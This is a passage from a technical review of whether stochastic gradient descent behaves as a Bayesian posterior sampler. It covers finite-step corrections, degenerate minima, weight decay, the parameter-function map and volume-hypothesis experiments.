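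According to Huang and Deng, the dispute remains open. Large errors may instead come from noise that grows with the distance from the minimum. In language models, other researchers trace them to Zipf's law, by which a few words are very common and most are rare. The Lévy description cannot be exactly right for a finite dataset, because at fixed weights there are only finitely many possible minibatches, so the gradient has a finite variance. The weights can still develop heavy tails over many steps, even if every random quantity in the algorithm is Gaussian.

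### Steps of finite size

A model with one weight shows this and also tests the premise of small steps. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, give each minibatch its own loss, $G\theta+\frac12H\theta^2$. The slope $G$ has mean zero and variance $c$, and the curvature $H$ has mean $a$ and variance $\Gamma$. Both are Gaussian and independent. An SGD step is $\theta\leftarrow(1-\varepsilon H)\theta-\varepsilon G$, so once the mean has settled at zero, the variance $v$ of the weight changes as

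$$v\leftarrow\big[1-2\varepsilon a+\varepsilon^2(a^2+\Gamma)\big]\,v+\varepsilon^2c .$$

The usual Langevin approximation leaves out the term $\varepsilon^2a^2$. The stationary variances are then

$$\text{SGD: }\ \frac{\varepsilon c}{a(2-\varepsilon a)-\varepsilon\Gamma},\qquad\qquad \text{Langevin approximation: }\ \frac{\varepsilon c}{2a-\varepsilon\Gamma},$$

provided that the denominators are positive.

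For $\varepsilon=0.5$, $a=1$ and $\Gamma=3.2$, the Langevin approximation predicts a finite variance of $1.25c$. For real SGD, the term in square brackets is 1.05, so the variance grows by at least 5% per step and more than 100-fold in 100 steps.

A typical run keeps returning to the minimum rather than diverging, because the average of $\log|1-\varepsilon H|$ is negative, about −0.6. Occasionally a sequence of unlucky minibatches throws the weight far from the minimum, and these excursions make the variance infinite. The weight still has a stationary distribution, but with power-law tails.

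This case is extreme because 29% of the minibatches have negative curvature. In milder cases, the approximation only gets the width wrong. Ignashin and colleagues measured this error in a language model with 6.6 million parameters. They started 50 runs from the same point and followed them along the 20 steepest directions, where the curvature was about 50. The Langevin prediction agreed with the discrete formula to within 3% at a learning rate of 0.001, but was about 23% below the measured variance at 0.01.

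The team had trained this network at a learning rate of 0.05, which would make $\varepsilon a$ about 2.5. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges when $\varepsilon a$ exceeds 2, even without noise, so no small-step theory around that point can describe the original training run.

The measured variances were about equal in all 20 directions, as they would be in a round cloud. But the curvatures ranged only from 46.5 to 55.8, so the variances under a posterior would have differed by no more than 20%. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the finite-step correction than for the round shape.

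These calculations also assume that SGD draws every minibatch independently, but ordinary training shuffles the data and uses each example once per pass. Ignashin and colleagues found that shuffling strongly reduces the spread between runs in a small network. If the weights barely move during a pass, the errors in the minibatch gradients nearly cancel by the end of it. A formula that assumes independent minibatches then overstates SGD's randomness, especially in flat directions, where independent errors would build up over many passes.

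### Directions that do not settle

The fourth premise requires positive curvature in every direction. If the curvature is nearly zero, almost nothing pulls the weights back, and with independent minibatches their variance after $n$ steps is roughly $n\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the minibatch gradient. Ignashin and colleagues observed this in an image classifier with 386 parameters and a language model with about 960, both small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly. The runs soon stopped spreading in steep directions but kept spreading in flat ones throughout the experiment. They could not test this in the larger language model because its reference point still had directions of negative curvature and so was not a true minimum.

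Weight decay limits the spreading. It adds curvature $\alpha$ in every direction, and the variance in a direction with total curvature $a$ settles after about $1/(2\varepsilon a)$ steps. With $\alpha=0.0005$ and a learning rate of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the variance in a flat direction takes about 10,000 steps to settle, or 26 passes through CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 128. At a learning rate of 0.01, it takes 256 passes.

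Even after SGD settles, its variance matches the posterior's only if the gradient noise happens to have the right size. If the per-example gradients have variance $c$ in a flat direction, the ratio of SGD's variance to the posterior's in that direction is $\varepsilon Nc/(2S)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $S$ is the minibatch size. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $c=0.0005$ and $N/S=400$, SGD would have only 1% of the posterior variance in that direction.

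### Drift along a valley

In some flat directions the weights drift instead of spreading. The two-parameter model $y=abx$ from the discussion of degenerate minima allows an exact calculation. Let $g$ be the minibatch average of $(abx-y)x$. An SGD step changes $a$ to $(1-\varepsilon\alpha)a-\varepsilon gb$ and $b$ to $(1-\varepsilon\alpha)b-\varepsilon ga$. Squaring both and subtracting gives

$$a^2-b^2\ \leftarrow\ \big[(1-\varepsilon\alpha)^2-\varepsilon^2g^2\big]\,(a^2-b^2).$$

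The quantity $a^2-b^2$ stays constant without weight decay and in the limit of tiny steps. *Neural Mechanics* (2023) derives such conservation laws from the symmetries of a network and shows that finite learning rates can break them. Here the term $\varepsilon^2g^2$ breaks the law and pushes the weights towards $|a|=|b|$.

Suppose the true product is 1, the inputs have mean square 1 and the targets have noise of variance 1. Then $g^2$ averages $1/S$ along the valley. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $S=128$ and $\alpha=0.0005$, minibatch noise shrinks $a^2-b^2$ by about 0.008% per step, and weight decay shrinks it by 0.01%. SGD therefore approaches the balanced points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, which have the smallest norm in the valley, and keeps no spread along it. With 50,000 examples and the same $\alpha$, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.14 along the valley.

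Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that gradient noise causes this kind of systematic motion for a broad class of continuous symmetries. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) extends the idea to sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once it reaches them. Many of these sets correspond to smaller networks. For example, two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. Noise can attract SGD to such a set, even though a posterior with a continuous density assigns the set probability zero.

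### Stuck on a degenerate line

Noise can also disappear before SGD reaches the region that the posterior favours. Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, compared two losses with two parameters:

$$(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^4 .$$

Both are zero along the line $w_1=0$ and flattest at the origin. They ran 1,000 SGD trajectories on each, with minibatches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01.

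On the first loss, the trajectories moved slowly along the line towards the origin, because minibatch noise pushed them off the line to where the gradient pointed partly towards the origin. On the second loss, they stopped wherever they reached the line, because every minibatch gradient is zero there and no noise moves the weights. Their final distribution therefore depended on where they started, whereas the posterior gradually concentrates at the origin.

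The second example is a weaker contradiction than it may seem. In the first loss, the learning coefficient is 1/3 at the origin and 1/2 elsewhere on the line, so the posterior concentrates at the origin as a power of $N$. In the second, the coefficient is 1/4 everywhere on the line, and only the multiplicity is higher at the origin. The posterior therefore concentrates at the origin only logarithmically in $N$, and at realistic values of $N$ much of it still lies elsewhere on the line.

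Corlouer and Macé ran SGD on a one-dimensional loss with one sharp and one degenerate minimum, and nearly all the trajectories left the sharp minimum within 500 steps. This matches the posterior, which concentrates near the degenerate minimum, but the way SGD escaped does not match Langevin dynamics. When the researchers moved the minima further apart, the barrier became higher and the sharp minimum became sharper, and SGD escaped more easily despite the higher barrier.

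Uniform noise behaves differently on such sets. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies Langevin dynamics in the limit where the loss is very strong compared with the noise, so that the process can move only where the loss is zero. Take the crossing valleys $V=a^2b^2$ and start on the line $b=0$, away from the crossing. If the loss has strength $\beta$, rapid fluctuations across the valley keep the average of $\beta V$ at one half. The force along the valley is then

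$$-\beta\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial a}=-\frac{2\beta V}{a}\approx-\frac1a ,$$

which pulls the process towards the crossing and becomes stronger as it approaches. In the limit, the process reaches the crossing and stays there.

The more general result describes motion towards regions with ever lower learning coefficients, or higher multiplicities when the coefficients are equal. Larsson suggests that this helps explain why stochastic training favours degenerate solutions. But the paper derives a candidate for the limiting process without proving convergence to it, and the method does not cover noise proportional to the Hessian. Corlouer and Macé found such noise near critical points in their models, which is why their trajectories could get stuck.

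### Training time is not sample size

The posterior switches between solutions as $N$ grows, but a network changes during training while $N$ stays fixed. Chen and colleagues drew this distinction for their toy network, where the sudden changes during training were separate from the posterior's switch between the pentagon and hexagon solutions.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* applies the same distinction to grokking, in which a network memorises its training data early and generalises only much later. In the paper's account, the memorising and generalising solutions both have almost zero loss, but the generalising one has the lower learning coefficient, so with enough data the posterior favours it. This preference does not change during training because the dataset is fixed, while the optimisation dynamics determine when SGD moves between the solutions.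 Weights taken during the long memorising phase are therefore a poor substitute for posterior draws.

### Late training as slow diffusion

Hennick and De Baerdemacker offer the most developed repair of the sampling argument, because they start from degenerate minima instead of assuming them away. In ordinary Brownian motion, the distance from the starting point grows like $t^{1/2}$. In their porous-material model of late training, dead ends and narrow channels slow the movement, so they fit a slower law,

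$$R(t)\sim t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)} .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the spectral dimension $d_s$ describes how quickly SGD reaches new parts of a low-loss region. In a language model with one million parameters, distance grew with the number of steps raised to a power of about 0.33, so ten times as many steps increased the distance by a factor of 2.2, instead of the 3.2 that an exponent of 0.5 would give.

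They then replace the many diffusion rates in different directions with a single coefficient,

$$D_\xi=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s},$$

where $\xi$ is the length over which the theory averages out small irregularities. If $D_\xi$ is constant within a region and the process has a steady state there, that steady state is $\exp(-L_N/D_\xi)$, in units where the friction constant is 1. Since the likelihood is $\exp(-NL_N)$, this is a tempered likelihood with temperature $T=ND_\xi$. Raising the steady state to the power $T$ recovers the likelihood, and multiplying by a prior gives the posterior.

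The main test used the two-moons dataset, a standard toy problem with two interlocking crescents. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 512 points, repeating the training from 500 random starts. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the share of SGD runs in each cluster with the share of samples from SGLD, which stood in for the posterior. SGD runs ended most often in a different cluster from SGLD samples. After they tempered SGD's distribution with $\xi=0.5$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and SGLD's distribution was only 0.009.

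That number measures agreement between a few cluster shares, not between distributions over thousands of weights. With two clusters, the divergence would be the same if one distribution put 95% of its mass in the first cluster and the other put 91.5% there. The researchers started the SGLD runs at SGD solutions selected for low loss and a low learning coefficient, and this choice may have influenced the shares. Hitchcock and Hoogland also note that SGLD is not guaranteed to sample the global posterior.

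Hennick and De Baerdemacker fitted the length $\xi$ by comparing how closely the distribution predicted with each value matched the observed SGD distribution. The choice of $\xi$ affects the direction of the correction. The paper's discussion assumes that diffusion is faster in regions with a lower learning coefficient, which is true when $\xi$ is above 1. When $\xi$ is below 1, including at the value of 0.5 used in the test, diffusion is slower in those regions.

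The distance measurements provide less support for the role of the learning coefficient $\lambda$ than the formula suggests. The researchers estimate $d_s$ by fitting the slope of $\log R$ against $\log t$ and multiplying by $2\lambda$, so $\lambda$ cancels when they use $d_s$ to predict the distance. Their test that $d_s$ never exceeds $\lambda$ only checks that the slope is at most one half. The good fits are evidence for slow power-law movement, but they do not show that $\lambda$ controls it.

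Replacing all the diffusion rates with one number is also hard to justify. The proof makes the error small by using a small learning rate or a large minibatch, which shrinks the noise in every direction but does not change the ratio between the noise in steep and flat directions. That ratio gave plain SGD's distribution the wrong shape in the earlier two-direction example.

Finally, Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume a steady state. They acknowledge that SGD might instead have a persistent flow, and they prove that no stationary distribution exists if even a small part of the distance keeps growing in proportion to time. They also say that the theory is incomplete for Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the learning coefficient correlated strongly with the distance travelled under SGD but not under Adam. Their work is evidence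 that correcting for accessibility can bring SGD closer to an approximate posterior in a small network, with the temperature and the prior supplied separately.

### What weight decay does

Interpreting weight decay as a Gaussian prior fails in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. If such layers follow all the weights, doubling every weight leaves the output unchanged, so the output depends only on the direction of the weight vector.

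A Gaussian prior with equal variance for every weight makes all directions equally likely, whatever that variance is, so the exact posterior over functions does not depend on $\alpha$. The MAP estimate does not exist, because shrinking the weights always reduces the penalty without changing the fit, and the direction is undefined at zero.

Yet $\alpha$ has a large effect on training. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, explain it through the norm $r$ of the weights. The gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector, so every gradient step makes the vector longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. If the minibatch gradient at unit norm has noise variance $\sigma^2$ in each perpendicular direction, the two effects balance at

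$$r^4=\frac{\varepsilon\sigma^2(d-1)}{2\alpha}.$$

A given step turns a short vector further than a long one, so a smaller norm makes training noisier. The stationary distribution over directions is $\exp(-L_N/\tau)$ with

$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\alpha\sigma^2}{2(d-1)}} .$$

Quadrupling $\alpha$ doubles this temperature, so stronger weight decay spreads the distribution over functions, whereas a tighter prior normally narrows it. The learning rate and $\alpha$ appear only as a product, and the distribution equals the posterior only at the one value of that product that gives $\tau=1/N$.

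These formulas assume equal noise in all directions, which isn't true of real networks. Even so, in experiments with trained networks the theory correctly predicted how the entropy of the stationary distribution, a measure of its spread, varies with the learning rate and weight decay. This supports the view that weight decay in normalised networks works by changing the dynamics.

Li, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, study a related conjecture that such networks reach equilibrium in on the order of $1/(\varepsilon\alpha)$ steps, rather than a number exponential in $1/(\varepsilon\alpha)$. For a learning rate of $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.0005$, $1/(\varepsilon\alpha)$ is 20,000 steps, or about 50 passes through CIFAR-10. Fast equilibrium would mean that real training runs could reach a stationary distribution, but that distribution need not be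 the posterior.

The prior interpretation has a different problem in AdamW, a widely used version of Adam. Adam divides the gradient for weight $k$ by a running root mean square, $\sqrt{v_k}$. AdamW applies weight decay separately, without this division. If training comes to rest with $v_k$ roughly constant, the average gradient $g_k$ satisfies

$$\frac{g_k}{\sqrt{v_k}}=-\alpha\theta_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g_k+\alpha\sqrt{v_k}\,\theta_k=0 .$$

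The second equation describes a minimum under a separate penalty for each weight, equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance $1/(N\alpha\sqrt{v_k})$. If two weights have root-mean-square gradients of 0.001 and 0.1, their implied prior standard deviations differ by a factor of ten. This is not a real prior, because it depends on the data and, since minibatch noise contributes to $v_k$, on the minibatch size.

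### Decaying the learning rate

The sampling argument also requires a constant learning rate, but practitioners usually reduce it towards zero by the end of training. In steep directions, the variance of SGD's weights is proportional to the learning rate, so reducing the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces their standard deviation by a factor of ten. As the rate approaches zero, the weights approach a local minimum of the penalised loss in those directions, so they are no longer a draw from SGD's distribution at the higher rate.

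Huang and Deng compare the effect of a falling learning rate on movement between basins to freezing. Early in training, noise may carry SGD from one basin to another, but once the learning rate is low enough, SGD stays in its current basin. The final weights then lie near the minimum of a basin that depends on the earlier dynamics. They are closer to a local MAP estimate than to a posterior draw, and the basin may not contain the highest mode.

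SGD may not reach the minimum along flat directions. One example is training for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 128, a learning rate that falls steadily from 0.1 to zero, and $\alpha=0.0005$. In a direction where the data provide no gradient, weight decay shrinks the starting value by a factor of about $e^{-1.95}$, to 14% of its original size. The final weights therefore still depend on the random starting weights, which affect neither the mode nor the posterior.

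## SGD as a sampler of functions

People use a network for its predictions, so it may not matter if SGD samples the weights incorrectly. A weaker claim than sampling weights from the posterior is that SGD finds each function with about the probability the posterior assigns to it. Some of SGD's failures in deep networks are then harmless. For example, when all the points in a valley compute the same function, losing spread along that valley doesn't change the predictions.

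### The map from parameters to functions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, state the claim using the parameter-function map, which takes each setting $\theta$ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network then computes. If we draw the weights from a distribution $p(\theta)$, such as the one that supplies SGD's starting weights, each function $f$ has probability

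$$P(f)=\int \mathbf 1[f_\theta=f]\;p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so $P(f)$ is the share of parameter space, weighted by $p$, that computes $f$.

A classifier with two weights shows how uneven these shares can be. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and its possible inputs are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. With independent standard Gaussian weights, it labels all three inputs 1 with probability 1/4 and all three 0 with probability 1/4. Four other labellings have probability 1/8 each. The remaining two are impossible because when both weights have the same sign, their sum has that sign too.

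If the training labels contain no noise, conditioning on the data $D$ removes every function that gets a training example wrong and rescales the rest:

$$P_B(f\mid D)=\frac{P(f)}{P(D)}\quad\text{if } f \text{ fits every example, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $P(D)$ is the total probability of the functions that fit. Suppose the only training example is $(1,1)$ with label 1. The function that labels everything 1 then has probability 1/2, and two others have 1/4 each, one of which also labels $(1,0)$ as 1. A function drawn with these probabilities therefore labels the unseen input $(1,0)$ as 1 with probability 3/4.

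This posterior differs somewhat from the earlier one. Its prior is the distribution of starting weights instead of the Gaussian that weight decay implies, and its likelihood is 1 for functions that fit the training data exactly and 0 for all others.

In many networks, $P(f)$ strongly favours simple functions. Algorithmic information theory gives an approximate upper bound,

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

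where $\tilde K(f)$ approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, the length of the shortest program that computes it, and $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. The intuition is that a function with a large share of parameter space leaves many weights free, so a short description is enough to specify it. But the bound would also hold if every function were equally likely, as Mingard and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence for the bias comes from sampling random networks and from proofs about simplified ones. The bias is not universal, since it fades in deep tanh networks whose starting weights have a large variance.

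### Random starts instead of gradient noise

SGD could match this posterior without relying on minibatch noise. One case is linear regression with more weights than training examples, noiseless targets and no weight decay, where gradient descent starts from weights drawn from a Gaussian prior with equal variance in every direction.

The gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training changes only the part of the weight vector that lies in their span. That part converges to the one value that fits the data, and the rest keeps its random starting value. Conditioning the prior on the data also fixes the part in the span and leaves the rest with its prior distribution. The final weights are therefore an exact posterior draw, a result that Mingard and colleagues credit to Matthews and colleagues. Weight decay would prevent this by shrinking the part that should keep its starting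 value.

Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic argument for deep networks. How often SGD ends at $f$ depends on its basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to $f$. The posterior probability of $f$ depends on the volume of weights that compute $f$. If those volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the functions with larger volumes probably also have larger basins. This makes it plausible that SGD's probability of finding a function correlates with the function's posterior probability, but it gives no reason to expect the two probabilities to be proportional.

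### Estimating the two probabilities

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They defined a function by its labels on 100 test images, so $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions fit the training data. They ran the training a million times from random starting weights, stopped each run after the first pass with no training errors, and counted how often each labelling of the test images appeared.

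Randomly drawn weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the team estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process. As the hidden layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs on any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, with a covariance matrix $G$ that depends on the architecture. Conditioning on the training targets $y$, coded as −1 and 1, then takes only linear algebra. The outputs on the test set $E$ are Gaussian with

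$$\text{mean } G_{ED}\,(G_{DD}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{covariance } G_{EE}-G_{ED}\,(G_{DD}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}G_{DE}.$$

The subscripts select the test and training inputs, and $\sigma^2=0.002$ is the noise variance. The team drew a million samples from this Gaussian and kept only the sign of each output, so each sample produced one labelling.

This method corresponds to squared-error loss. Cross-entropy has no exact formula, so Mingard and colleagues used expectation propagation, an approximation that can badly underestimate probabilities. To compensate, they rescaled its results by a factor of 3.59 for the MNIST network and 115,000 for a network that classified film reviews.

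With squared-error loss, the two sets of frequencies agreed closely. The probabilities of the common labellings usually differed by less than a factor of ten, and the same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's. The average test error of a single draw was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Neither figure is the error of a prediction averaged over the posterior.

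The correlation also appeared for convolutional networks on images of clothing, for a small dataset of radar measurements, and for several variants of SGD. It was weaker for the film reviews, where the labellings found in both samples accounted for 77% of the optimiser's probability and 54% of the Gaussian process's, but those samples were small.

In one experiment, Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior without the Gaussian process, by drawing $10^{10}$ random weight settings and keeping those that fit the training data. This was feasible because the problem was small. The network had seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, and the training data were 32 of the 128 possible inputs. The frequencies with which SGD found different functions again correlated with their posterior probabilities, but with cross-entropy loss, SGD found the most probable functions about twice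 as often as the posterior would predict. A temperature below 1 would produce a similar shift towards the mode of the distribution over functions.

### From correlation to "almost Bayesian"

The Gaussian process results are good evidence that the architecture itself is biased towards functions that generalise. Only about one in $10^{25}$ labellings of the 100 test images has three or fewer errors. Posterior draws average 1.61% errors, so the accurate labellings must have far more probability than the others.

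The comparison uses logarithmic axes, which makes it harder to judge how closely SGD follows this posterior. If a function has posterior probability 0.5 and SGD reaches it with probability 0.05, the two agree to within a factor of ten, but SGD will usually return some other function. The comparison also covers only labellings common enough to appear in about a million runs. Mingard and colleagues report that posterior probabilities vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but they can only conjecture that SGD follows the same pattern over most of that range.

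Part of the correlation can be explained more simply by both methods tending to misclassify the same images. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a labelling is roughly a product of 100 factors, one per image. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same images will therefore give similar probabilities to each labelling, even when those probabilities span a wide range. Suppose one method misclassifies three difficult images with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01, and another with 0.2, 0.15 and 0.02. The eight possible combinations of errors range in probability from about 0.6 down to 0.0003, but the two methods' probabilities for the same combination never differ by more than a factor of 3.5. This similarity is real, but it does not require posterior sampling.

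The choice of optimiser also matters more than it appears to on the logarithmic plots. The posterior does not depend on minibatch size, yet the error of Adam with cross-entropy rose from 1.13% with minibatches of 32 to 2.67% with minibatches of 512. At a minibatch size of 128, the error was 1.02% for RMSprop and 2.63% for Adagrad.

The agreement weakened further when the posterior was less concentrated. After the team randomised 20% of the training labels, SGD's error was 13.4% and the Gaussian process's was 5.8%. The labellings found in both samples accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. With only 1,000 correctly labelled images, Adagrad's error was 2.68%, lower than the Gaussian process's 5.29%.

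Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how tuning improves them, and present their result as an answer to the first question. For that question, the difference between 1% and 3% error is small compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But "almost Bayesian" is too strong a description of how SGD samples, because the differences between optimisers are as large as the error rates.

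### The debate about the result

Joar Skalse, one of the paper's authors, defended the work in online forums. By his summary, the paper makes two claims. Functions that generalise well take up a lot of room among the possible weight settings, and SGD's chance of arriving at a given function grows roughly in proportion to the room it takes up. He called "Bayesian" one way to express the second claim and accepted that the word could mislead. If every starting weight were zero, for instance, SGD would not behave like a sampler from the starting distribution.

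Some critics argued that SGD stops at the edge of the region that fits the data, whereas random sampling covers the whole region. The usual reply is that in many dimensions nearly all the volume lies close to the edge. Skalse added that training for longer made little difference. In the paper, 64 more passes through the data reduced Adam's error from 2.20% to 1.73%. They also moved the frequencies with which Adam found each function closer to the posterior's, whereas one commenter had predicted they would move further away.

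Other critics questioned the measures of simplicity. They argued that treating a function as a list of labels ignores the distances between inputs, so it may miss smoothness, which matters for interpolation. Skalse replied that most complexity measures rank functions similarly, and that estimating probabilities by sampling requires a finite set of functions.

He also gave a counterexample to the idea that every short program has a large volume. Copying a string of bits is a very simple task, but an ordinary network that learns it only from odd numbers will not generalise to even ones. A blogger who wrote about the research agrees, in the discussion *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks*, that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here.

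### The volume hypothesis with few examples

Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. This is a claim about the posterior alone. It could be true even if SGD did not sample from the posterior, and even if SGD generalised better than a typical random fit.

They drew random weights until a network fitted the training data, a procedure called guess and check. They reported that these networks generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD.

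In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) trace this result to how Chiang and colleagues chose SGD's starting weights. They compared SGD-trained networks with randomly sampled ones, collecting 2,000 of each kind that fitted the same 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. When SGD started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original study, its networks averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for the random ones. With standard starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3%.

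Large starting weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss and its gradient are already small. SGD then almost stops, with the decision boundary still close to some of the images. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change the class it predicts. The posterior over classifications is therefore the same for both ranges of starting weights, and SGD can match it for at most one of them.

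Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks improved SGD but not random fits, and that deeper networks made both worse. Their experiments used at most 32 training images in two classes, because guess and check soon takes too much computation with more images. A random labelling matches 32 binary labels only about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

### What theory says about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results in both directions for matrix factorisation. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements, such as some of its entries. The model is a product of weight matrices, optionally with a nonlinear function between them. Its width is the size of the inner matrices, and its depth is the number of matrices.

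As the width grows, random fits become no better than random draws that ignore the data. The entries of the product approach independent Gaussian variables, so knowing some of them gives no information about the others. For Gaussian weights, the advantage of random fits over such draws is at most of order one over the square root of the width. The theorem requires an antisymmetric activation, such as tanh, or no activation. For two factors with no activation, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix when the measurements are suitable, so it is provably better than random sampling there.

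Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random Gaussian matrices is close to rank one after rescaling. If the unknown matrix also has rank one, almost every random fit is close to it, and the probability of a poor fit falls roughly as one over the depth. Experiments on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements showed both trends.

The width theorem is compatible with the success of the infinitely wide Gaussian process on MNIST because the inputs differ in the two settings. In matrix factorisation, each column of the matrix is the network's output on a separate input, and these inputs are orthogonal. An infinitely wide random network with an antisymmetric activation gives independent outputs on orthogonal inputs. In MNIST, two images of the digit seven overlap, so their outputs are correlated, and the label of one provides information about the label of the other.

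The width theorem also assumes that the threshold for fitting the measurements stays the same as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter threshold at each width might restore good generalisation.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a positive result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They draw the weights uniformly from all settings within a bounded range that fit the data. Suppose a small network of width $w$ and depth $\ell$ can already represent the true function to within a chosen tolerance. Then a random fit of width $W$ and depth $L$ has, with high probability, an error rate of at most about

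$$\frac{w\,\ell\,W L}{N},$$

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the number of inputs and outputs. The error rate is the probability that the output misses the truth by more than the tolerance. The proof embeds the small network in the large one in a huge number of slightly different ways, and these copies take up more volume than the fits that generalise badly.

For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the product is 300,000. This is a big improvement on counting the roughly 9 million weights between the large network's hidden layers, but with 50,000 examples the bound is still above 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound also grows with $W$, so it does not contradict the finding that width can hurt random fits. Madhow and Wang extend the result to data with a fraction $\epsilon$ of wrong labels, which adds an error of order $W\epsilon$.

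### Counting binary networks

Yang and colleagues (2026) found support for the volume hypothesis on larger datasets. They used techniques from molecular dynamics to estimate how much parameter volume corresponds to each combination of training loss and performance on new data. In many of their models, most of the volume at low training loss contained networks that performed at least as well on new data as those trained with carefully tuned SGD, although in one example this was not true of wide enough networks.

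*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) suggests that dataset size explains the conflict with Peleg and Hein. The paper tests this on datasets of 30, 300 and 600 images, each with all ten classes, from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

Their networks have binary weights, each −1 or 1, so volume is a count of weight settings. The base network has 75,958 weights and about $10^{22{,}866}$ settings. They aim to estimate the density of states $g(A,Q)$, the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Guess and check cannot do this because settings that fit 600 images are far too rare.

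The Wang–Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics, instead learns the counts as it moves through the settings:

1. It proposes flipping a few weights, usually between three and nine, and computes the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. It accepts the change with probability $\min\{1,\,g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\}$, using its current estimate of $g$.
3. It multiplies the estimate for the pair of accuracies where it now stands by a factor that starts at $e$, which discourages it from returning there.
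4. Once it has visited all the pairs about equally often, it replaces the factor with its square root and continues.

Suppose one pair of accuracies has a thousand times as many settings as another. For the walk to visit both pairs equally often, each setting in the larger group must have a thousandth of the weight of a setting in the smaller group. The relative counts can therefore be calculated from the weights that equalise the visits. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks over overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged settings between them. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

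The number of settings that fit every training image peaks at one test accuracy and falls steeply on either side, so a setting drawn at random from them will almost certainly have a test accuracy near the peak. On MNIST with the base network, the peak was at 28.5% with 30 training images and 75.0% with 600. Minibatch training reached 55.9% and 81.7%, respectively. The table gives the lead of minibatch training over random fits in percentage points.

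| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The lead shrank in every case as the number of images rose from 30 to 300, but from 300 to 600 it grew slightly in three of the six. These increases may be noise, since the accuracy of minibatch training varied by several points between runs. Random fits also improved with width in five of the six comparisons at a fixed number of images, which differs from the matrix theorem and from Peleg and Hein's results.

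The gap narrows partly because minibatch training performs poorly in these networks. Full-batch gradient descent reached 88.5% on MNIST with the base network and 600 images, 13.5 points ahead of random fits. Measuring the gap in percentage points also overstates the convergence, because any gap must shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. Depending on the network, random fits made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 MNIST images, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the ratio fell for all three networks.

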